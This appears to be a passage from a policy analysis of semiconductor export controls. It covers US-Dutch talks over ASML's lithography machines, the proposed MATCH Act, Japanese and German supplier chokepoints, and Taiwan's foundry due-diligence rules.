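In October 2022 the United States put controls on eleven types of American chipmaking tool and then asked its allies to do the same. The controls first hurt American firms, Lam Research most of all. In November, Dutch trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher said Washington could not simply impose changes on her country, "because the Americans need us too". In January 2023 President Biden brought up immersion lithography machines with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House. Later that month his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, reached a deal with the Dutch that neither side published.

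The Dutch issued their rule in June 2023, and it took effect in September. It required a licence to export any immersion machine with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, which covered ASML's three most precise models. The government then granted licences that let ASML keep shipping those models until January 2024. Dylan cites reports that 21 DUV machines went to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's total sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, and its share of immersion machine sales rose from 26 to 45 percent.

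In October 2023, Washington acted on its own to set a zero de minimis threshold for the next tier of immersion machines, those with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres, if they were going to an advanced Chinese factory. A machine built in the Netherlands then fell under US law if it contained any controlled American content.

In November 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo raised the licences for the top tier with ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink too. The Dutch government, which had not expected so many machines to go to China, revoked the licences for two of the three models in January 2024. In September 2024 it brought the second tier under Dutch licensing, and the United States stopped applying its own rule to those exports. A last American rule, in December 2024, covered ASML machines re-exported from third countries.

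| Immersion machines | Overlay, in nanometres | Dutch licence needed | US claim over Dutch exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i, 2050i, 2100i | 1.50 or less | From September 2023 | Left to the Dutch |
| NXT:1970i, 1980i | Above 1.50, up to 2.4 | From September 2024 | October 2023 until the Dutch aligned, for advanced factories |
| Less precise models | Above 2.4 | No | None; the MATCH Act would cover them |

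China still accounted for 70 percent of ASML's immersion machine sales in 2024, presumably in part because Chinese firms bought ahead of each new rule and chose models the rules did not yet cover. The controls shut China out of the most precise machines, but for a while they seem to have increased the total number delivered there.

### What former officials said about the talks

Dylan wanted to find out whether controlling a chokepoint gives a middle power leverage, and chose ASML because leverage is most likely there. If even ASML gives the Dutch little, weaker chokepoints should give their owners less. The research took a few weeks and was based on interviews with senior former officials from both sides. Dylan coded the answers on three points: whether the Dutch would have acted on the same timeline without American pressure, where any Dutch leverage came from, and why Washington held off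 using the foreign direct product rule.

Interviews supported the view that the Dutch would not have restricted lithography exports without US pressure. A former American official said they acted because Washington was forcing them to. Dutch interests also support this view. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. Dutch policy on China had hardened, but it was mainly about relying less on Chinese imports.

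American officials could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start, and one called it a "pistol on the table". Some worried that allies would respond by redesigning their machines to avoid American parts. But officials held back mainly because the Biden administration had promised to repair alliances and preferred persuading allies to coercing them. None of the former US officials questioned cited the risk of Dutch retaliation. Several thought in hindsight that they should have moved faster.

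Dylan also sets out evidence on the other side. The October 2022 controls hurt American firms first, and US officials described them at the time as a down payment to bring allies along. The controls also answered a Dutch complaint that American deposition and etching tools were helping China manage without EUV. The complaint made technical sense, because some methods of splitting a pattern replace extra exposures with extra deposition and etching. The Dutch took months to put the January deal into law, and ASML sold heavily in the meantime. Even the zero de minimis rule helped The Hague, because Dutch ministers could tell Beijing that Washington had forced them to act. Interviewees also credited the Dutch with a small team of very capable officials, close coordination with ASML and Rutte's personal attention.

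Dylan discounts most of this. Washington would not have imposed the 2022 controls unless it expected them to hurt Chinese chip production. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so the delay was planned. The Dutch revoked the licences soon after American officials found out about them.

The reply about the timetable is the weakest of the three, because a government can also bargain for a slow timetable. The study shows fairly well that American officials did not fear a Dutch embargo, but it is less convincing on a milder kind of influence. American officials wanted the Dutch to cooperate willingly, and they put up with months of unwelcome sales to get that. The Dutch gained time and some say over how the rules worked, but they did not change the outcome, since both tiers eventually came under control.

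The sample is probably also small. Dylan does not give the number of interviewees in the text, and a few weeks does not allow for many. The Americans had all left government and had reason to present the decisions they recalled as restraint, while Dutch officials may find it convenient to say they were coerced. Interviewees may also have feared retaliation without mentioning it. But their silence on retaliation fits ASML's dependence on American parts, since it would have no EUV machines to sell without Cymer's light sources.

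### What the MATCH Act would ban

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the U.S. House and Senate on 2 April 2026. Its sponsors include Republicans John Moolenaar and Pete Ricketts and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. The 27 March draft (U.S. House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026) has two main prohibitions.

One control applies to the whole of China and a few other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. It covers chipmaking equipment that none of those countries makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The covered equipment must include every DUV immersion machine, whatever its overlay. Licensing officials would have to refuse all applications except those for existing factories owned by companies from outside those countries.

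The other prohibition applies to particular factories, including any plant in China that makes advanced chips, any plant that Huawei or the foundry Hua Hong has ever owned or controlled, and the plants of Chinese toolmakers. These factories could not receive any equipment, parts or servicing that US law can be extended to cover. The draft's definition of servicing includes remote troubleshooting, training and software updates.

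Allies that make such equipment would have 150 days from enactment to adopt the same controls, or others with the same practical effect. US officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps. If the ally missed the deadline, BIS would have to apply US controls to its exports. BIS could claim jurisdiction over the machines directly or restrict how the American components inside them may be used. For ASML, banning the use of Cymer's lasers in machines bound for China would probably be enough. Washington could lift its controls if the ally aligned later, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its own. The law would expire after five years.

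This turns roughly what happened between October 2023 and September 2024 into a procedure with a deadline. The deadline is very short for the Dutch, who took about six months to bring a much narrower rule into force in 2023. The Dutch government also has limited legal power over services, so it would probably need new legislation to match the ban on servicing.

CSIS goes further and argues that the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot control anything beyond the Wassenaar lists on their own. That is hard to reconcile with the Dutch rules of 2023 and 2024, which did so under a public-security clause in EU law. CSIS is more convincing on American capacity. BIS has lost many experienced staff, including people who negotiated earlier agreements of this kind, and has reduced contact with foreign governments. An ally that wanted to align in 150 days might struggle to find anyone in Washington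 to settle the details with.

### What ASML stands to lose

ASML made 27 percent of its 2025 revenue in China, according to CSIS, and expects about 20 percent in 2026. Most estimates of what the bill would cost ASML start with servicing, which brings in $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year from China. IO+ reports that as much as $9 billion in Chinese sales could be at risk. That figure is better read as an upper limit because it includes every kind of sale to China, even those the final text might still allow.

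Supporters argue that ASML will lose the Chinese market anyway. Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push the company out. Since the end of 2025, China has required chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic firms, which suggests he is right about Beijing's intentions.

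ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill's limits on sales will only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Critics of the servicing ban add that Chinese engineers could take apart and copy the machines they have. That may happen, but they could do it today, and China still makes hardly any lithography equipment of its own. Ending servicing would hurt Chinese output well before copying could make up for it.

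The harm would spread beyond AI chips. China's two main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML equipment, and CSIS warns that cutting them off would raise memory prices worldwide during a severe shortage. Higher prices would also seriously hurt American data-centre builders, which supporters of the bill have to weigh against the damage to Huawei and SMIC.

### The bill in Congress and the reaction in Europe

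Lawmakers began to soften the bill within weeks. By mid-April they were working on a narrower version that still kept a nationwide ban on ASML's immersion machines, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that in July Senate leaders planned to add it to the annual defence policy bill, together with two bills on AI chips. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

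Even so, according to Reiners (2026) in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, the bill looked unlikely to pass until November, when a scandal broke over Nvidia chips smuggled to China through Singapore. The scandal weakened Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had persuaded President Trump to go easy on enforcing chip controls, and strengthened the members of Congress who wanted tougher controls.

The Dutch had been lobbying against the MATCH Act for months, with help from the royal family. In November they stepped up their public opposition, and the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and would put Europe at a disadvantage. He said that if Congress passed it, the Dutch would ask the Trump administration not to enforce it (Stan 2026, *Dutch minister says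 US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The next day Prime Minister Rob Jetten promised to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

The European Commission's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, backed the Dutch on the principle that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on one another. Sjoerdsma has been in touch with other European governments about a common response, but export licensing remains largely a national power in the EU, so the Dutch government still decides on ASML's licences.

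On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip bills to the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. By then negotiators had replaced the outright ban on servicing with a requirement for US permission. The size of that concession depends on how often BIS would grant permission.

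The MATCH Act's future remained uncertain despite Scott's support. The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said it was too broad, needed changes and might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not make them in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). As of 8 December, Congress was aiming to pass the defence bill before the end of the year, and Sjoerdsma was travelling to Washington for two days of talks.

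### Has Dutch leverage grown since 2023?

The Dutch are resisting American pressure harder than in 2023, when they criticised it and then adopted their own controls within months. In 2026 the prime minister and the trade minister have both promised to do everything they can to stop the bill. Tone is a poor measure of leverage, though, since Schreinemacher sounded just as firm in November 2022, two months before the deal.

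The Netherlands would have leverage if American decisions changed because the Dutch might withhold something. In their reported statements, Sjoerdsma and Jetten have appealed to sovereignty and the damage to Europe's industry, but neither has threatened to withhold EUV machines. The bill has become milder since April, and allied lobbying may have helped, but American politics explains most of what has happened to it. A smuggling scandal revived the bill, and an American senator raised the doubts that may now delay it.

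The most important change is in the White House. In 2023 the administration wanted the controls but held back out of regard for its allies. Trump shows them much less regard, but he also wants good relations with Xi Jinping, and Reiners expects that the White House would have room to leave the toughest provisions unenforced. Sjoerdsma's fallback of asking for non-enforcement is therefore realistic, though it depends on a president's goodwill, which could end, and a later administration could start enforcing the law as soon as it took office.

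The risk from China has also grown. In 2023 the Dutch could say that American law left them no choice. In 2026 Beijing adopted decrees under which foreign companies risk heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. If those decrees apply to ASML's service contracts, the company could no longer use an American order as an excuse, and it could be punished whichever government it obeyed.

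If the bill passes and BIS enforces it, the Dutch will choose only whether Dutch or American law blocks the machines. If it fails, or if Trump leaves it unenforced, the Dutch government will still decide whether China gets less precise immersion machines and repairs for the ones it has. If the Dutch refused to align and Washington tolerated it, that would be the best sign so far that they have real leverage. Even then, it would be hard to tell how much of the outcome was due to the Dutch and how much to Trump's interest in a deal with Xi.

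## Japan and Germany: tools, materials and optics

ASML's EUV machines contain German mirrors and a German laser, and chip factories can't use the machines without Japanese equipment and chemicals. These suppliers are less famous than ASML, but several are about as hard to replace.

### Four Japanese products

A chip factory usually connects each lithography machine to a coater-developer, which spins each wafer while dripping photoresist onto it to form a thin, even film. After the exposure, the coater-developer washes away the soluble resist. An EUV machine is useless without a coater-developer, and Tokyo Electron makes practically all the coater-developers that work with EUV.

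Photoresist is a consumable made for one wavelength and often for one customer's process. It degrades within months even in cold storage, so chipmakers can't stockpile it for long.

Mask inspection finds flaws in the pattern before the factory copies them onto thousands of chips. An EUV mask is a mirror, and a flaw buried under its reflective layers may show up only in EUV light. Lasertec makes the only commercial machines that inspect masks with EUV light. KLA's tools use other wavelengths or electron beams and catch many of the same flaws.

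After the wafer is finished, manufacturers mount each AI processor on a substrate, a small layered board that links its thousands of contacts to the server. The food company Ajinomoto makes the packaging film that insulates the board's copper layers from one another.

The shares below are rough industry estimates, and the last column is an inference from shelf life and normal stocks.

| Product | Main Japanese makers | Japanese share | If deliveries stopped |
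|---|---|---|---|
| Coater-developers | Tokyo Electron, Screen | About 90% | Existing lines run for years if they get spare parts; new lines cannot open |
| Advanced photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm, Sumitomo Chemical | About 90% | Factories stop within a few months |
| Mask inspection with EUV light | Lasertec | 100% | Production continues; new chip designs take longer and fail more often |
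| Packaging film | Ajinomoto | Over 95% | Factories keep running, but within months nobody can package their processors |

Across all chip materials the Japanese share is lower, about 48 percent according to Fortune (2024). A cutoff of photoresist would do the most damage in the shortest time. Lam Research sells an alternative process that lays resist down as a dry film, and South Korea's Dongjin Semichem has supplied some EUV resist to Samsung. But a chipmaker has to test a new resist on each layer where it will be used, and that can easily take longer than its stock of the old resist would last.

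### How Japan controls exports

Japan controls exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which covers goods in Article 48 and technology in Article 25. An exporter needs a licence from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) for anything on the control list, though it can use a bulk licence for about 40 trusted destinations. Allen and Goldston trace the modern system to 1987, when American intelligence found that Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union milling machines for submarine propellers. Japan tightened its law under American pressure. Article 48 also lets the government control goods that no multilateral body has listed, if exporting them would "obstruct the maintenance of international peace and security".

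Japan's trade ministry, METI, added 23 categories of chipmaking equipment to its export control list on 23 May 2023, with effect from 23 July (Lu, *Japan to restrict the export of advanced chip manufacturing equipment*). The categories include wafer-cleaning tools, EUV mask testers and every immersion lithography machine, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Japan's controls on immersion machines were therefore broader than the Dutch ones, which at first covered only ASML's three most precise models.

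METI was more lenient about granting licences. A Japanese official said the ministry would not deny applications by default and would allow exports whenever possible, according to Reuters' *As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China*. Tokyo Electron and Kokusai Electric, which makes deposition tools, expected little effect on their business. In the first three quarters of 2024, around half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment still went to China.

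American officials and members of Congress kept asking Japan for more controls, including limits on Tokyo Electron's repairs of restricted machines already in China. Beijing threatened to retaliate if Tokyo agreed, according to Fortune (2024). Japan still tightened its controls gradually. In September 2024 it added some electron microscopes and technology for the newest transistor design. In January 2025 it proposed 21 more items and put 42 organisations on its list of end users of concern. The resulting controls, due to take effect at the end of May 2025, cover chip-testing equipment, silicon wafers and photoresists, according to WorldECR (2025). Including photoresists is sensitive because METI can put pressure on a customer by delaying licences, as it did to South Korea in 2019.

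### Japan between Beijing and Washington since 2025

In February 2025 President Trump and Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba agreed to keep aligning their export controls. Japan's relations with both the United States and China have since become more difficult. China began retaliating in November 2025 over Japanese remarks about Taiwan, but some of its measures have affected the chip trade. In June 2026 it placed 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist (Hsiao, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*, 2026). In September it imposed deposits of up to 99.2 percent on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use to grow thin films (Fortune, *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical*, 2026). Japan leads production of the high-purity gas, so the measure also raises costs for Chinese factories.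 Beijing presumably thinks they can find it elsewhere or soon make it at home.

Tokyo expected more American help than it got, according to analysts in The Star's *China's pressure campaign tests Trump's commitment to Japan* (2026). Trade with the United States was also unsettled. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs and he announced new ones. Japan's industry minister then faced questions about the two countries' trade agreement, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026).

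Combined sales in China by Japan's five largest chip toolmakers fell 10 percent in the financial year to March 2026, the first such fall, according to Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs 'backfire'* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and the experts it quotes blame Japan's own export controls. Nikkei Asia, which compiled the figures, attributed the fall to Beijing's support for Chinese toolmakers. Nikkei's explanation probably accounts for more of the fall, because METI had been granting export licences freely.

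The MATCH Act would give Japan the same ultimatum as the Netherlands. The House committee's version gives allies 240 days to align, while the Senate bill gives them 150, according to Hamamoto (2026), whose company advises Japanese exporters. He lists Tokyo Electron, Canon, Hitachi High-Tech and Screen among the firms the act would affect, and several of the Japanese makers earn over 30 percent of their revenue in China.

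### Zeiss mirrors and Trumpf lasers

Zeiss coats each EUV mirror with alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Every boundary reflects a little of the light, and the spacing makes the reflections reinforce one another. Even so, a mirror returns at most about 70 percent of the light that hits it. On its way to the wafer the light meets roughly eleven reflecting surfaces, counting the mask, so the share that arrives is:

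0.70^11 ≈ 0.02

If a rival's mirrors and masks reflected 65 percent, the share of light reaching the wafer would be 0.65^11, or about 0.9 percent. The machine would need more than twice as long to expose each wafer, so even slightly less reflective mirrors are a poor substitute. The mirrors must also be smooth to within a fraction of a nanometre, or the image blurs.

Trumpf's carbon dioxide laser drives the light source. Its first pulse flattens a droplet of tin into a disc, and a second, much stronger pulse turns the disc into a plasma that emits EUV light. Japan came closest to an alternative with an EUV source that Gigaphoton, a subsidiary of the machinery maker Komatsu, developed using lasers from Mitsubishi Electric, but no chipmaker uses it in production.

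ASML also owns just under a quarter of Zeiss's semiconductor business. In May 2026 the European Commission approved a German grant of €222 million towards a new Zeiss factory for chip equipment, according to Global Trade Alert's *Germany*.

### What Berlin can control

Germany can restrict exports on its own under its Foreign Trade and Payments Act to protect essential security interests, foreign relations or public order. Its national control list has 20 dual-use items that no multilateral agreement covers, and the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control decides on licences. In July 2024 the government added chipmaking items to the list, including equipment for wafer inspection and dry etching.

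Germany can't blacklist a Chinese chip company, or write an export control for China alone, except through EU sanctions, which need the consent of every member state. The EU's common list of dual-use goods binds Germany, but the EU can't decide individual licences, so a German government that opposed controlling an item on the list could approve every application to export it.

The EU single market is the main constraint on Germany's export controls. Germany could refuse a licence for a mirror going to China, but Zeiss's EUV mirrors go to ASML in the Netherlands, and most dual-use goods move between EU countries without a licence. The EU's dual-use regulation lets a member state require a licence for such a transfer if the goods will later leave the EU, but not if they will first be processed in another member state. Building the mirrors into a machine would presumably count as processing.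 To block these shipments, Germany would have to invoke a general security exception, almost certainly over Dutch objections.

In March 2024 senior American officials wanted Germany to block exports of Zeiss's optical components to China, but the German government was reluctant. The Centre for European Reform (2024) attributed this to fear of Chinese retaliation and to the exposure of Zeiss and Trumpf, which both sell and manufacture in China. On 30 November 2026, at a meeting of EU trade ministers, Germany backed Dutch opposition to the US MATCH Act, along with France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. Zeiss warned that the American measures could disrupt chip supply chains worldwide.

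### Why neither threatens Washington

Both countries meet the first of Dylan's conditions for leverage, control of something the leading power can't easily replace. Japan does better on the second, relative cost. Photoresist is a tiny part of a chip's cost, so halting supply would cost Japanese firms far less than it would cost their customers. A halt in German mirror supplies would shut down Zeiss's EUV business along with ASML's.

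Most AI processors are made in Taiwan, so a Japanese embargo meant to put pressure on Washington would hit TSMC first. It would affect Nvidia and the American cloud companies only after Taiwanese output fell, and by then Japan would have badly hurt a neighbour whose security it cares about.

Neither country meets the third condition, the ability to withstand escalation. Both rely on the United States for defence and export many cars there. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Washington could respond even to a cooperative middle-power project with licence conditions on advanced processors, tighter cloud contracts, tariffs on chips or pressure through security ties. Japan's Noetra project, which is building AI models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Japan's dispute with China makes American protection even more valuable to it.

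Brookings also argues that these positions "should not be treated as instruments of pressure", because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. This is advice about prudence and doesn't show that a threat would fail. Japan also has legal reasons for restraint. It has no statute authorising unilateral trade retaliation, according to Chambers' legal guide *International Trade 2026* (2026). The government would have to present an export halt as a matter of international peace and security, which would be an awkward claim to make against the United States, the guarantor of Japan's defence.

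After Japan restricted exports of certain chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea subsidised domestic makers of those chemicals. A supplier that wants to stay necessary has good reason not to remind its customers of their dependence, since they may respond by developing alternatives.

Japan may still have gained something quietly, since it kept a lenient licensing policy. Its exemption from the zero de minimis threshold is weaker evidence of a gain, because the Netherlands also received one. The exemption also looks more like a reward for alignment than a response to fear.

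### Could Japan fill the gap in older equipment?

If the Netherlands or the United States withheld tools from China and Japan did not, the effect would depend on the type of tool.

| Tool | Main sellers outside China | If only Japan kept selling |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | No effect |
| DUV immersion lithography | ASML, Nikon | China gets a few machines a year |
| Older lithography without immersion | ASML, Nikon, Canon | China could replace many of the machines |
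| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Kokusai | China could replace many tools, after adjusting its processes |
| Coating and developing | Tokyo Electron, Screen | Little changes, since Japan already supplies most of them |

For immersion machines, the Dutch decision matters far more than the Japanese one, because ASML sells more than a hundred a year and Nikon only a handful. Mixing the two brands is also awkward, because each machine distorts the pattern differently, so the layers line up less well.

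Japan's Gigaphoton also makes lasers for DUV immersion machines and has supplied them for ASML's machines as an alternative to Cymer's. A US ban based only on jurisdiction over Cymer's lasers could therefore be avoided by using Gigaphoton's. Washington could close this gap by claiming jurisdiction over the whole machine because it contains American chips.

In etching and deposition, by contrast, Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam Research and Applied Materials. Japan's large sales to China in 2024 suggest, but don't prove, that Japanese tools replaced American ones. Chinese factories were stockpiling tools from every foreign supplier at the time, and many of those tools were for older chips that the American controls did not cover.

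Japan is more pivotal than the Netherlands for controls on etching, deposition, cleaning and coating tools, provided that Washington leaves the decision to Tokyo. The MATCH Act would take that decision away from Tokyo if BIS enforced the law. China's own toolmakers are strongest in etching and cleaning, so the value of Japanese cooperation is likely to shrink there first. Its value should last longer in coater-developers and photoresist, where Chinese firms are further behind.

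## Taiwan: chip fabrication and packaging

Most of the tools and materials that Dutch, Japanese and German firms supply for AI chips end up in the factories of one Taiwanese company, TSMC. It is a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs and sells none of its own. Designers share their most valuable secrets with a foundry, and they have less to fear from one that doesn't compete with them. Samsung and Intel, the only other companies outside China that can make comparable chips, also sell chips of their own.

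### Why AI processors pass through TSMC

A designer sends the foundry a file that describes every layer of the chip. The foundry prints the layers onto wafers over several months and cuts the wafers into dies, the bare pieces of silicon that become chips. The designer tailors the file to one foundry's process, so moving to another foundry means redoing much of the work, which can take a year or more.

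AI processors also have very large dies, so small flaws matter more. A simple model assumes that flaws land at random and that one flaw ruins a die:

share of good dies = e^(−area × flaws per unit of area)

A phone processor covers about 1 square centimetre and a large AI processor about 8. The flaw rates in this table are invented.

| Flaws per square centimetre | Good phone processors | Good AI processors |
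|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |

A foundry with twice as many flaws as another gets about a tenth fewer good phone chips, but less than half as many good AI processors. Designers make many flawed dies usable by switching off the damaged part, so the real gap is narrower. It still helps explain why Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all use TSMC for their main AI processors. SMIC makes Huawei's AI processors, and Samsung makes processors for the American firm Groq and has a contract with Tesla.

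TSMC earns most of its revenue from its newer processes. In the last quarter of 2025, 3-nanometre chips brought in 28 percent of its wafer revenue, 5-nanometre chips 35 percent and 7-nanometre chips 14 percent. Nvidia's H200 belongs to the 5-nanometre family, and its 2026 generation, Rubin, uses 3 nanometres.

Packaging is at least as concentrated as fabrication. TSMC makes a thin sheet of silicon wiring, sets the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on it, and mounts the assembly on a substrate. One bad joint can waste a good processor and several expensive memory stacks, so customers are slow to try a new packager. Akimitsu's concentration score for advanced packaging is 8,100, about what a market gets when one firm holds 90 percent of it. ASE, also Taiwanese, takes some of the overflow.

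Outside Taiwan, TSMC mostly makes older chips. The plans below are those it had announced by early 2026.

| Location | Most advanced process in use | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 2 nanometres, since late 2025 | 1.6 nanometres in late 2026, 1.4 in 2028 |
| Arizona | 4 nanometres, since late 2024 | 3 nanometres in 2027, then 2 and below |
| Kumamoto, Japan | 12 to 16 nanometres | A second plant at 3 nanometres |
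| Dresden, Germany | Under construction | 12 to 28 nanometres from late 2027 |
| Nanjing, China | 16 nanometres | None more advanced |

TSMC expects Arizona to hold about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below once it finishes building there. Packaging there has lagged behind. When the Arizona plant began making Nvidia processors in 2025, it had no advanced packaging line, so the wafers had to go to Taiwan to be packaged.

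### How a foundry checks its customers

A foundry can ask who designed a chip, who will use it and how powerful it is. The first question doesn't help much if the customer is secretly ordering for someone else. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but in October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese designer that was not on the US Entity List. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

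CSIS researchers estimated in 2025 that more than two million of these dies had reached Huawei, enough for a million Ascend 910C processors, which use two each. Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more. A large die with connections for stacked memory is easy to recognize as an AI processor, so the design was probably better evidence than the customer's name.

BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes it as one of two rules meant to work together, and it outlived the other, the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS now presumes that a logic chip made at 16 nanometres or below is an AI processor for data centres. The foundry or packager needs a licence to ship it unless it can rebut the presumption.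 A notice in the Federal Register refers to three ways of doing so:

1. BIS has approved the designer by name, or the designer counts as "authorised", a provisional status for firms that meet set criteria.
2. The foundry does the packaging itself and confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packager on BIS's approved list confirms the same thing.

Authorised designers face extra checks and quarterly reporting, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. BIS had planned to start phasing out the status in April 2026 but postponed the date.

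The transistor count is an estimate:

count = transistors per square millimetre that the process allows × total area of the logic dies

TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, so a chip reaches the 30-billion-transistor limit at roughly 330 square millimetres. At 16 nanometres the density is about 29 million, and a chip would need more than 1,000 square millimetres. Lithography machines can't print a die larger than about 858 square millimetres, so at 16 nanometres only a package with several dies could reach the limit. The foundry knows the density and the die area, so it doesn't have to rely on the customer for them. Counting every die in the package also stops a designer from evading the limit by splitting one big chip into small ones. But if another company does the packaging, the foundry can't see which dies are combined, which is why BIS also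 approves packagers.

In June 2026 two US senators, one from each party, asked for tighter rules on foundries that make AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries (Taipei Times, *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole*, 2026). The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November went further. Many smaller designers without approved status had relied on keeping each chip's transistor count under a limit, according to the South Korean journalist 이 (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 2026). BIS has now closed that option to any designer whose location or ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country of concern. It did the same for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company there to use the option. These designers now need approved or authorised status, or their foundry needs a licence.

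TSMC halted the affected orders, according to two people cited in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Another source said some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect. Chinese designers can generally still use its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. The approved designers include Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese firms MediaTek and Realtek, but no mainland Chinese company. TSMC now also checks customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including when the order comes from a subsidiary in Europe or the United States.

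These checks catch more front companies, but they also affect harmless chips. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, notes that the rule reaches manufacturing processes about a decade old and threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars. Foundry checks also can't stop the smuggling of American-designed chips. TSMC may lawfully make a processor for Nvidia, and by the time a smuggler gets it, the chip is inside a server that another company built.

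TSMC follows BIS's rules whatever Taiwan's government decides, so the government is not pivotal for keeping Chinese designs out of TSMC's factories. It has more influence over smuggling, because many smuggled servers start out in Taiwan, where its police and customs officers can stop them.

### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan requires export licences for a list of strategic high-tech commodities and keeps a separate list of foreign organisations that need extra scrutiny. In June 2025 its trade authority added 601 names to the list of organisations, including Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries. TSMC already had to treat both companies as off limits under US law. The listing mattered more for Taiwan's smaller suppliers of materials, equipment and factory construction, some of which had worked on plants linked to Huawei.

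Taiwan's export controls still have gaps. A researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) wanted Taiwan to review organisations that the United States listed before 2022, without copying every American listing. Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports a larger gap: unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were not a crime in Taiwan as of June 2026. Officials were then considering controls on chips above a set level of computing power. The economy ministry responded to the reports by publishing an updated list of foreign organisations, according to TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026).

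In November the ministry planned to align Taiwan's rules with the US foreign direct product rule under a trade agreement with Washington (Chuang 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*). Shipments that US law already forbids would then presumably be illegal under Taiwanese law too. On 6 December the ministry said it was still "reviewing supporting measures" and gave no details (Hürriyet Daily News, *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*). Two days earlier Nvidia had said it was re-examining certain shipments in Taiwan.

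New American rules requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Southeast Asia are already hurting Taiwanese server makers. Gigabyte has put some orders from the region on hold while it waits for licences, according to 蕃新聞's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026), and Southeast Asia accounts for 20 to 25 percent of its server business. Researchers at a Taipei institute warned that China's new rules against foreign sanctions could expose Taiwanese engineers in Shanghai to prosecution or exit bans.

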